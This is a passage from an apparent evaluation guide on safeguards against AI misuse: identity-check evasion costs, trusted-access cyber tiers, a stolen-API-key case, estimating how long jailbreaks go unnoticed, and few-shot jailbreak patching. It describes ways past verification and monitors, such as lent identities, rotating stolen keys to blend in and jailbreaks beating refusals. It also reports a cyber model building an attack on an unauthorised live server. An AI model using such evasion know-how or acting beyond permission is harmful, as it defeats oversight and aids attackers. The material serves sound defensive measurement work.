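| Forged document | $25 | 5% | 50% | $1,000 |
| Forged document, better detector | $25 | 1% | 50% | $5,000 |
| Lent identity | $100 | 95% | 80% | about $130 |

The better detector makes forgery five times as expensive, but an attacker who can find someone to lend an identity still pays about $130. Detecting lent accounts after verification would do more, raising the cost to about $530 if only 20% of them lasted 30 days. The evaluation should report the cost of the cheapest route open to the chosen adversary for the number of accounts they need. An adversary might get one account by asking a friend, but would have to recruit strangers or buy in bulk to get 500.

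Testers can legally measure some of these numbers, including how many consenting volunteers pass the check and how long their accounts last after they hand them to someone else. Testers would need the authorities' permission to submit forged passports, and buying stolen accounts would pay a criminal and might expose a victim's data. They can check asking prices on black markets, but some sellers are swindlers and some of the accounts will no longer work. The developer can also work out how banned users passed the check, though this leaves out everyone the developer failed to catch.

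Small samples are also a problem. Suppose an authorised team makes 60 attempts with forged documents at $25 each and never passes. The true pass rate could still be as high as 5%, using the shortcut of dividing three by the sample size. The evaluator can conclude that a verified account obtained this way probably costs at least $500 ($25 divided by 5%), but not that forgery is impossible. Even that conclusion assumes that the team was as skilled as the adversary and that its attempts were independent.

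### Genuine users who can't get through

A developer could make false accounts very expensive by rejecting nearly everyone, so an evaluation should report the number of genuine users rejected alongside the cost of a false account. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products on nearly 4,000 people for the US General Services Administration. The best product rejected about 10% of genuine users and the worst about half, according to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). Biometric Update gives the worst rate as 53.1%, plus or minus 8.2 percentage points.

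Two of the five products treated demographic groups equally. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. Age can matter too. In the first DHS round, active liveness tests failed 9% of people aged 18 to 45 but 20% of those aged 46 and over. To find such differences, evaluators need enough people in each group. If a product rejects 10 out of 100 people in one group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%, so the true rate could be much higher than in other groups.

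Low light can make liveness systems reject many genuine users. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial systems on 634 volunteers with three phones. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office light, seven systems rejected fewer than 3% of users on every phone, but in low light only one did. One system rejected nobody in office light but rejected 66% of people in low light on one of the phones. The study didn't include any attacks, so it can't show which systems were also secure.

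All of these trials leave out people who have no acceptable document. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 genuine users to verify themselves and 50 have no valid photo ID. If the system rejects 10% of the other 950, it turns away 95 people, and the vendor will report a 10% rejection rate. But 145 of the 1,000 users, or 14.5%, couldn't verify themselves. The evaluator should count everyone the developer asks for ID, including people who give up or refuse.

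Some people will refuse to verify their identity because of privacy concerns. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona, Anthropic's vendor, collects templates of users' facial geometry, which count as biometric data. Anthropic says it doesn't use verification data to train models, but its staff can view the records through Persona when necessary, such as to review an appeal.

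Protecting privacy can also make it harder to catch banned users who return. To recognise a face or document from an earlier account, the developer or its vendor has to keep a record of it, and the longer they keep it, the more people a data breach could harm. The evaluator should find out when they delete each kind of record and test whether the system recognises returning users before and after that date. If a vendor deleted face templates after 90 days, a test one week after a ban might find that the system recognises nearly everyone, but a banned user who waited four months could pass as a new customer.

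## Checking trusted-access tiers

Trusted-access programmes give some users weaker safeguards than everyone else, so a mistake about one of these users can do more harm than a mistake about an ordinary account. Mistakes are also easy to make, because attackers and defenders can send the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code".

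### From pilot schemes to tiers

OpenAI began its programme in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals and an invitation-only route to more permissive models. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks and can analyse compiled software without its source code.

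In August OpenAI split the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red. Red members get the specialised models, but not all members get them at the same time. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went to a small group of them first. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Cyber, is coming to Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative*.

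When Anthropic vetted customers for exemptions from its weapons classifiers in 2025, it checked whether each organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policy and how well it protected information.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release widely. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) puts the number of initial partners at about 50, while Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* puts it at about 40. A separate Cyber Verification Program offered lighter safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic merged the two programs in October, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports. Since November, approved life-sciences organisations have also been able to use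 the newest Mythos model, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory.

The OpenAI terms below come from the company's help pages. The Anthropic terms come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

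| Tier | Who may apply | Main evidence | What members may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Identity or business verification | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, company-wide secure login | Penetration testing and exploit development, with specialised models |
| Anthropic, Defense | Security teams, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Identity verification | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws |
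| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Business verification, phishing-resistant login, controlled credentials | Penetration testing and simulated attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized | A few organisations authorised to test high-risk systems | Review together with the US government | Tests on systems such as power grids, with the fewest blocks |

Members still face some restrictions. For example, Anthropic blocks its Red Team members from deploying ransomware. OpenAI leaves the lighter safeguards off by default, so an administrator has to enable them for particular people or projects. Members may not use them in products for outside customers. OpenAI also added monitoring for rule-breaking with GPT-6 Cyber, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

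### Auditing admissions and refusals

An evaluator can check whether a trusted-access tier admits the right people by having new reviewers reassess a random sample of past applications, both approved and refused.

An illustrative programme has 3,000 members and 1,000 refused applicants. Reviewers recheck 300 members and find none who should have been refused. By the rule of three, which divides three by the sample size, up to 1% of members, or 30, could still have been wrongly admitted. The reviewers also recheck 100 refusals and find that 20 of the applicants met the criteria. That suggests about 200 wrong refusals in total, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 130 to 290.

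New reviewers who read the same documents may repeat the same mistakes. With the developer's authorisation, the evaluator should therefore also submit test applications, such as one from an invented consultancy with a plausible website but no clients.

Some people abandon their applications before getting a decision. Individuals applying for Daybreak Blue need a paid plan and a physical security key, and OpenAI checks for both before verifying their identity. Someone who gives up at that stage may not be recorded as a refusal, so the evaluator should count everyone who starts an application.

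Meeting a tier's admission criteria establishes little about an applicant's intent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected "bug bounties" of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had broken into. Companies pay these rewards to people who report security flaws. If the claim is true, he acquired the sort of record that can help an individual researcher qualify for Anthropic's Defense tier. The same report covers a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. The students' identities and qualifications could have been genuine.

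When a developer bans a member of a trusted-access tier, it can check what evidence that member gave when applying. If many banned members relied on bounty records, the developer should give those records less weight.

### Comparing stated purpose with use

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that broader access requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. An identity check establishes only who the user is.

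An example in the same post shows why the other two matter. The user asks for an attack on a named live server but gives no proof of permission. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tries it on a test service. OpenAI may establish permission elsewhere, perhaps when it approves the member's planned work. The evaluator should find out where it does so and whether anybody checks the answer.

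The basic test is to sample sessions and compare each target with the systems the member is authorised to test. Suppose reviewers read 200 sessions and find 150 within the approved scope, 4 outside it and 46 where they can't tell. As with disputed accounts, they can count the unclear sessions first as within scope and then as outside it, which gives a range of 2% to 25% for the share outside the scope.

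Reviewers can't read conversations that the developer doesn't keep. Some business customers have "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't store their requests in the usual way. Anthropic generally requires retention for its cyber programme, but it lets some approved organisations go without it until a new system is ready that will store the data in the customer's own cloud. For GPT-6 Cyber, API projects with zero data retention generally need an extra arrangement called Private Safety Processing, which is described in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The evaluator should report what share of trusted use nobody could review afterwards.

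Cloud resellers can create a similar gap. OpenAI warned in April that it may have less direct visibility into who is making a request and why when access runs through another company's platform. Members can now reach Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock, so a sample drawn only from OpenAI's own service would miss those who do.

### How quickly access ends

OpenAI tells administrators to allow about 10 minutes for a change to workspace settings and up to about 15 for API settings. If switching access off takes about as long as switching it on, most of the delay in removing a bad member will come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

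The evaluator should record when the first misuse, the first alert, the decision to revoke and the last successful request occur. To measure the delay between the last two, testers can send a harmless request every minute from a test membership after the developer revokes it. They should try every route, including sessions already open and agents already running, because a block on new logins may not stop either.

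People also lose their entitlement without doing anything wrong, for example when they leave their employer. The member organisation then has to remove them, and the evaluator can compare the dates staff left with the dates their access ended. OpenAI required existing individual members to have a physical security key by 1 October 2026 to keep their access, so it could also count how many members without a key still had lighter safeguards on 2 October.

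### What one compromised member could do

Some members will probably turn out to be malicious or lose control of their accounts. Anthropic has published a test that helps to estimate the damage. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each:

| Access | Trials blocked at some point | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50 | 0 |
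| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

On this test, someone with a stolen Defense account could complete 8% of the trials, compared with 68% for someone with a stolen Red Team account. Both percentages are rough because the 50 trials cover only ten challenges. A thief with a Defense account might also exceed 8% by rewording blocked requests. Help Net Security gives no result for the Specialized tier, where a compromised member could probably do the most damage.

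OpenAI measured how often its models comply with high-risk requests, such as bypassing a login. Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue. Through Daybreak Red, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

By these figures, a stolen Blue account is hardly more useful for such requests than an ordinary one. But OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says that Blue removed the separate systems that screen requests, leaving GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals to stop the most dangerous ones. A Blue member with a jailbreak that defeats those refusals might get far more than 2% of these requests completed. The evaluator should repeat the test with known jailbreaks at each tier.

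A simple estimate of the damage combines success with the time to revoke:

completed operations = attempts per day × success rate × days until access ends

If a thief makes two attempts a day (an illustrative number) and keeps access for 21 days, they would complete about 3 operations at the Defense rate and about 29 at the Red Team rate. Revoking access after one day would cut these totals to about 0.2 and 1.4. Real targets may be easier or harder than the benchmark, so the comparison between tiers is more reliable than the totals.

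### A key stolen for three weeks

An API key is a secret code that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies it may be able to use the owner's account. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole API keys from companies' software vendors. One attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks, and in that time compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a non-profit.

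Anthropic doesn't say that the key belonged to a trusted-access member, and it found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. The case is still a useful test because Anthropic also reports that some groups seek restricted models through trusted-access programmes. One criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

If the key had belonged to a trusted member, these controls might have applied:

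| Control | Would it have stopped the thief? |
|---|---|
| Vetting at admission | No, because the rightful owner would have passed |
| Security key or company login | Probably not, because a program using an API key doesn't log in as a person |
| Searching black markets for leaked keys | Only if the thief had offered the key for sale |
| Accepting requests only from approved network addresses | Yes, unless the thief worked from inside the owner's network |
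| Keys that expire after a day | Within a day, unless the thief could steal new ones |
| Comparing targets with the member's approved scope | Yes, once the thief had attacked the retail chain |

The list of approved addresses should have stopped the first request. OpenAI requires such a list by default for API access to GPT-6 Cyber, but its onboarding guide doesn't mention this default for other Daybreak models. Thieves who have broken into a company may also be able to send requests from its machines. In that case, the comparison of targets should have caught the misuse, probably on the first day of an attack, because the owner had no reason to break into a French retailer.

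An ordinary customer has no approved list of targets, so the developer has to recognise an attack from the requests themselves. Monitoring for unusual volume may not reveal a stolen key. In another case in the report, a hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month and rotated them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

Anthropic's account of the ShinyHunters case says roughly how long the misuse lasted but not when the first alert came. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company took three weeks to notice the misuse or noticed it early and acted slowly. A developer could measure detection and response times separately by simulating a similar case with a member's consent. Authorised testers outside the member's network would use one of its keys to attack a server they own, and record when the first block, alert and revocation came.

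### Wide access or a short list

In April 2026, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of people to its trusted-access tier, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations.

OpenAI argues that access should be wide because attackers are already experimenting with AI and defenders of every size need the same help. It wanted to decide who gets access using objective criteria, such as identity checks. Its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," according to Axios.

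The case for a short list is that a few organisations can fix widely used software before attackers get similar tools. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic considers this an undercount because it covers only 33 organisations. But a vulnerability remains dangerous until somebody fixes it, and Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches so far. The results show that a small group can find many vulnerabilities, but they don't show that a larger group would have done worse.

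A short list also leaves fewer accounts to steal. If each member had a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, a programme with 40 members would have an 18% chance of at least one compromise that year, while one with 3,000 members would average about 15. These numbers are illustrative. A large company with thousands of staff and vendors is probably easier to compromise than one careful researcher.

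A tier with more members can pose more risk even when each member can do less. Suppose the 3,000 members have Defense access and the 40 have Red Team access. If every compromised member made one attempt at Anthropic's test success rates, the larger group would complete an average of 1.2 operations a year (15 compromised members × 8% success rate) and the smaller group about 0.14 (0.2 × 68%). A developer that checks only its most powerful tier could miss most of the risk, unless the attacks that tier makes possible are far more harmful.

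The two approaches have since moved closer together. Anthropic expects many companies to qualify for its Defense tier, and OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to a small group at first. Google now also offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, according to Shao.

### Who gets left out

Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download open-weight models and remove the guardrails, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by The Vanguard USA. Neither company lets individuals apply for its red-team tier, however skilled they are, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions.

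Part of OpenAI's reply is *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. That should help a water company that can't afford the models, though not an independent researcher who can afford them but isn't eligible for Red. Anthropic's Defense tier does accept small security firms, open-source maintainers and some individuals, but Defense members completed far fewer tasks than Red Team members on Anthropic's own test.

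US foreign policy may also affect whether defenders in other countries are admitted. Anthropic reviews applicants for its Specialized tier together with the US government, so a power company in another country may need the approval of a government it has no say in. The government may know about threats that Anthropic doesn't, which is a reasonable argument for involving it, but it could also favour applicants from allied countries.

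OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists members abroad: NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. These are all public bodies in Europe or the NATO alliance, so the list is weak evidence about how OpenAI would treat a private hospital in Kenya.

An evaluator can test for such differences by submitting pairs of authorised applications that differ only in the applicant's country or size. Suppose the developer admits 40 of 50 American applicants and 25 of 50 otherwise identical Kenyan ones. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and the developer would have to give a reason for it other than the quality of the applications.

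## Estimating how long a new jailbreak goes unnoticed

Vetting limits who can reach a model's most dangerous capabilities, but someone who gets in with a working jailbreak can keep using it until the developer notices. Anthropic forecast that publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days, which leaves little room for delay. If a new jailbreak appears every 100 days and takes 10 days to patch, going unnoticed for another 30 days would raise the share of days it is available from 10% to 40%. A claim about rapid response therefore needs estimates of both how long jailbreaks go unnoticed and how long they take to patch.

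### Finding the first use

The evaluator needs three dates: when somebody first used the jailbreak successfully, when a system or an outsider first raised an alert, and when a person at the developer first recognised the problem. Discovery lag is the time between the first and third dates. The alert date helps explain the lag. If the alert came early and waited in a queue, the developer needs more reviewers rather than a better classifier.

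Recognition can come long after the first alert, because an alert rarely shows what caused it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic at first detected only "suspicious activity" and had to investigate to establish that it was espionage.

To find the first use of a jailbreak, the evaluator works backwards from a known case. They search the stored logs for the jailbreak's exact wording and then for variants. Next, they search the other activity of every account that used it. They also have to read each early match, because the model may have refused that request.

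In the earlier example, the man's jailbreak appeared to go unnoticed for six days, from 2 to 8 March. Suppose the developer now searches its logs and finds that a stranger used the same wording successfully on 11 February. The lag was then 25 days, and the exposure window was 29 days instead of ten. If an offline classifier had flagged the man's account on 3 March, 20 of the 25 days passed before the alert, and the other five passed before a reviewer looked at it.

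Lags vary a lot, so an average can mislead. Suppose the developer estimates the lags for ten jailbreaks as 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 20, 45 and 209 days. The mean is 30 days, although seven of the ten lags are under ten days. The median is 5 days, which doesn't reflect the one jailbreak that accounts for 70% of all the unnoticed days. The developer should publish the whole list, or at least the median, the longest lag and the share above a limit that suits the threat. For a weapons project that takes months, the limit might be 30 days, which two of the ten lags exceed. For a quick hacking task, it might be one day, which eight exceed.

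### Why measured lags come out too short

Jailbreaks that the developer hasn't noticed are missing from the list, and they probably include the ones with the longest lags. Their absence can also create a false trend. A jailbreak first used three weeks ago can be on the list only if the developer noticed it within three weeks, so the lags recorded for recent jailbreaks are always short. To compare two periods fairly, the evaluator can count only jailbreaks noticed within, say, 90 days of first use, and wait until 90 days after the later period ends.

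Log retention limits hide a jailbreak's early use. If the developer in the example kept logs for only 30 days, the lags of 45 and 209 days would both appear as 30, and the mean would fall from 30 days to about 11. The evaluator should record such lags as "at least 30 days". Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A 30-day search can find current work, but it can't show when that work began if it started earlier. Some traffic leaves even less to search. The same report describes a platform for virologists that used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content of its requests.

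A weak search also dates the first use too late. People reword jailbreaks as they pass them on, and a search for the exact wording will miss the earlier versions. The evaluator can test the search by having a colleague hide 20 known variants in a copy of the logs. If the search finds only 12, the earliest date it gives for a real jailbreak may well be too late. A search that is too loose may match harmless conversations from months before and give a date that is too early, but reading the matches should correct that.

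### Including cases that are still unnoticed

Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They know that each of these patients survived at least that long, but not how much longer each will live. Leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Statisticians call such cases "censored", and survival analysis uses the partial information they provide.

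A developer can use the same method on test activity that it plants on the live service, because it knows when each case began. Suppose it plants ten cases and watches them for up to 60 days. Staff notice five of them, on days 2, 5, 9, 20 and 45. Two tests end early for unrelated reasons, on days 12 and 30, and the other three are still unnoticed on day 60. The numbers are illustrative:

| Day | Cases still running and unnoticed | Noticed that day | Share unnoticed, all ten cases | Share unnoticed, only the five that staff noticed |
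|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 58% | 20% |
| 45 | 4 | 1 | 44% | 0% |

The fourth column uses the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time staff notice a case, the evaluator multiplies the previous share by the fraction of running cases that stayed unnoticed. On day 20, five of the six running cases stayed unnoticed, so the share falls from 70% to 58% (70% × 5/6). The median lag is the day the share drops to half or less. The median is 9 days if the developer counts only the cases its staff noticed and 45 days if it counts all ten.

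Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the median starts at 2 days and has no upper limit, because many cases were still unnoticed when the study stopped. The method also assumes that tests that ended early were like the others. If testers quit whenever they expected to be caught, the estimated lag would be too long.

Survival analysis can't correct for real jailbreaks that nobody has discovered, because they aren't in the data. It can account for censored cases only because the evaluator knows they exist. Planted cases avoid this problem only to the extent that they resemble real misuse.

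### Zero-days and intrusions

Computer security has older estimates of this kind for zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws before their public disclosure. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) searched records of files downloaded on 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited flaws disclosed only later. It found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Searching AI logs for a known jailbreak is much the same method and has the same limitation, because the study could include only flaws that somebody eventually disclosed.

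In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits from a private research group, some of them still unknown to the public. They used survival analysis to include those exploits and estimated an average life of 6.9 years. This is longer than 312 days partly because they counted from the group's discovery of a flaw rather than from the first attack. The group also had a strong incentive to keep its exploits secret, so they may have lasted longer than most.

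The usual measure of how long a computer network intrusion goes unnoticed is dwell time, the number of days an attacker is inside before the victim finds out. *M-Trends 2025*, a report by the security company Mandiant, gives a median of 11 days for 2024, down from 416 days for 2011. These figures cover only the intrusions that Mandiant investigated. Some of the fall comes from extortionists who announce themselves. The median was 5 days when the attacker told the victim and 26 days when another outsider did. If more people posted their jailbreaks online, an AI developer's median time to discover one could also fall, even without its monitors getting better at finding the secret ones.

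### Who notices first

A developer can learn of a jailbreak or an abusive operation by several routes, each with its own blind spot:

| Route | Earliest it can work | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline classifier | Soon after the first use | Jailbreaks that also fool the classifier, and traffic that nobody stores |
| Bug bounty | When a researcher finds the same jailbreak and reports it | Jailbreaks that the finder keeps or sells |
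| Threat-intelligence vendor | When somebody discusses or sells it where the vendor is looking | Private use and sales in closed groups |
| Public post | When the finder publishes it, which also informs attackers | Anything that people keep secret |
| Victim | After the harm | Attacks in which the victim can't tell that a model helped |
| Another company | When the same people use that company's service | People who use only one service |

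Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations and explains how the company found each one. Seven came from its own detection or investigations. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, provided the lead for another, and OpenAI provided the lead for the ninth after a banned user returned to its platform. OpenAI also began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

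Security firms' publications can also help, because a developer can search its sign-up records for email addresses linked to phishing and then date the first misuse by any matching account. The accounts in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) overlapped with hacking groups that Proofpoint and Volexity had described publicly, and one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages.

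These cases don't establish which route is fastest, partly because companies choose what to publish and partly because once one route finds a jailbreak, the others may never get the chance. Suppose a bounty report arrives on day 3 and the developer fixes the jailbreak that day. Nobody will learn when the offline classifier would have found it. In estimating the classifier's detection time, the evaluator should treat the case as censored at day 3, meaning that the classifier had not found the jailbreak by then, and not count it as a success or a failure.

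The value of a route can also change. Anthropic planned to compare its rewards with what universal jailbreaks sell for elsewhere, because people who can get more on a black market have less reason to report what they find.

### Running monitors on bug-bounty traffic

Anthropic's 2025 plan to run its monitoring classifiers on bug-bounty traffic would also let it measure how long the classifiers take to flag a new jailbreak. Participants report the jailbreaks that work, so Anthropic could look up when each one first succeeded and when the classifiers first flagged it.

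Suppose participants report 40 jailbreaks, and the monitor flags 34 of them within a day of the first success but never flags the other six. The developer could report that the monitor flags 85% of reported jailbreaks within a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 94%. The developer should keep the six missed jailbreaks in the calculation as censored cases.

That result includes the time to an alert but not the time a person then takes to understand it. On the live service, that person would also have to pick the alert out from thousands of false ones. The sample also leaves out participants who find a jailbreak and don't report it, unless the developer checks every answer in the programme for harmful content.

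Bounty hunters also have little reason to be discreet, and heavy use is easier to notice. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers sent several requests per second at their peak, and Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually led to its detection. The evaluator should therefore measure the lag in harmful answers as well as in days. If a monitor raises an alert only after 20 such answers, a bounty hunter may trigger it within an hour, while a careful misuser who asks one question a day will get almost three weeks of help.

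### Dates in published cases

Few cases in AI companies' threat reports include enough dates to calculate real lags. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which limits when the undated bans could have happened. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned accounts without dating their first use, their detection or the bans. It mentions late 2025, but that date refers to related accounts on X whose posts don't appear to contain text from ChatGPT.

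| Case | Start of activity | Detection | Ban | What the dates allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign | No date | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | No lag |
| About 70 fake news sites run from France | Sites set up in mid-2025, first use of Claude undated | 11 September 2025 or later | December 2025 or later | No lag |
| Pro-Russian news desk for Moldova | Before the election of 28 September 2025 | No date | December 2025 or later | No lag, but at least nine weeks from use to ban |
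| Russian software for a drone swarm | Mid-May 2026 | No date | By the end of August 2026 | Lag of at most about 15 weeks |
| Platform for virologists | No date | May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request | May 2026 | No lag, but less than a month from alert to ban |
| Bird flu researcher | No date, but several weeks of use | May 2026 | No date | No lag |
| OpenAI's two influence campaigns | No date | No date | No date | No lag |

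None of these cases gives an exact discovery lag. The drone case comes closest, because Anthropic must have noticed the project before it banned the accounts. The nine-week figure for the Moldovan case is valid only if the editor used Claude for the claims he or she spread before the election, and it could also include time that Anthropic spent investigating after it had noticed.

The reported detection date for the fake news sites is ambiguous. Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. That could be the day Anthropic noticed, or only the day the articles appeared. If Anthropic noticed that day, it took at least 11 weeks to ban the account. If not, it may have noticed months later and acted within a day.

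The length of an observation period also doesn't show how long misuse went unnoticed. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas on a network of dating apps during two weeks in April 2026, but the apps may have been running for much longer. The three weeks of misuse with the stolen API key aren't known to be a detection lag either.

Companies could fix most of this by adding the dates of first known use, first alert, recognition and ban to each case, along with how far back their logs go. Giving only the month would usually be precise enough to be useful without telling attackers much about how the company caught them.

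### Whether poor reporting channels add to the delay

Sometimes a well-meaning person knows about a jailbreak and the developer doesn't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that this happens too often because researchers have nowhere safe to report jailbreaks. By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting them. For jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, both companies require researchers to apply to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

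Requiring researchers to sign an NDA could lengthen the lag before a developer learns of a jailbreak. Some researchers may refuse to sign and keep the jailbreak to themselves. Others may publish it on social media, where the developer and attackers learn of it on the same day. A researcher who does sign may be unsure whether the NDA lets them warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness, so that developer may remain unaware after the first has been told.

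A company can also receive a report and not act on it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. xAI had its first alert that day. It may have fixed the problem without answering, but an outsider can't tell, and the delay between alert and fix might not have ended.

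The argument is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it with experience and examples rather than measured delays. Both have also reported jailbreaks themselves and found dealing with developers frustrating. A developer could test the claim by asking everyone who submits a jailbreak when they first got it to work, then comparing that date with the dates when they reported it and when an employee read the report. Someone would have to survey researchers outside the programmes to learn about people who never report.

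Anthropic's reporting channels allow a rough comparison. Anyone can now report hacking jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model without signing an NDA, and can tell other affected developers and publish after agreeing on the timing. If researchers report sooner through this channel than through the closed bounty for weapons jailbreaks, that would be some evidence for Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument. It wouldn't be conclusive, because only the closed programme pays and the two cover different kinds of jailbreak.

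NDAs do have a purpose, since publishing a working jailbreak before the fix is live may help people misuse the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. If so, faster reports would shorten the discovery lag but might not shorten the exposure window much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with Google, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

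They also want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, alert every affected developer and publish statistics, including how long fixes take. It would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI, an early-stage tool that researchers from several American universities released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. A clearinghouse could record when a researcher found a jailbreak and when each developer heard about it. To calculate the discovery lag, it would also need the date anyone first used the jailbreak, which it could get only from the developers' logs.

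## Testing whether a patch generalises from a few examples

Blocking a jailbreak's exact wording is easy, but a useful patch also has to stop attacks the developer hasn't seen. Evaluators can test this by having the developer build a patch from a few examples and then trying other attacks on it.

### Patching from one example per strategy

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, built a benchmark for such patches called RapidResponseBench. The method they tested has three steps:

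1. The developer observes one or more successful jailbreaks.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind each one and writes many similar attacks that ask for other harmful things. The researchers call this proliferation.
3. The developer updates a defence using the observed attacks, the generated ones and some ordinary requests that it should allow.

The researchers generated about 1,000 attacks per strategy, although some didn't reproduce the original strategy faithfully. They then compared five defences. Three rely on a guard, a classifier that screens requests before they reach the main model.

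| Defence | How it uses the examples | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Trains the guard further on the attacks | Best on the same strategies and on variants |
| Few-shot guard | Shows the guard the five most similar known attacks with each request | Lost less on variants than text patterns or embeddings did |
| Embeddings | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the requests | Lost much of its effect on variants |
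| Text patterns | Has a model write search patterns, then blocks any request that matches one | Strong on the same strategies, much weaker on variants |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder about safety to the user's request | Sometimes did better on variants, but gained little from the generated attacks |

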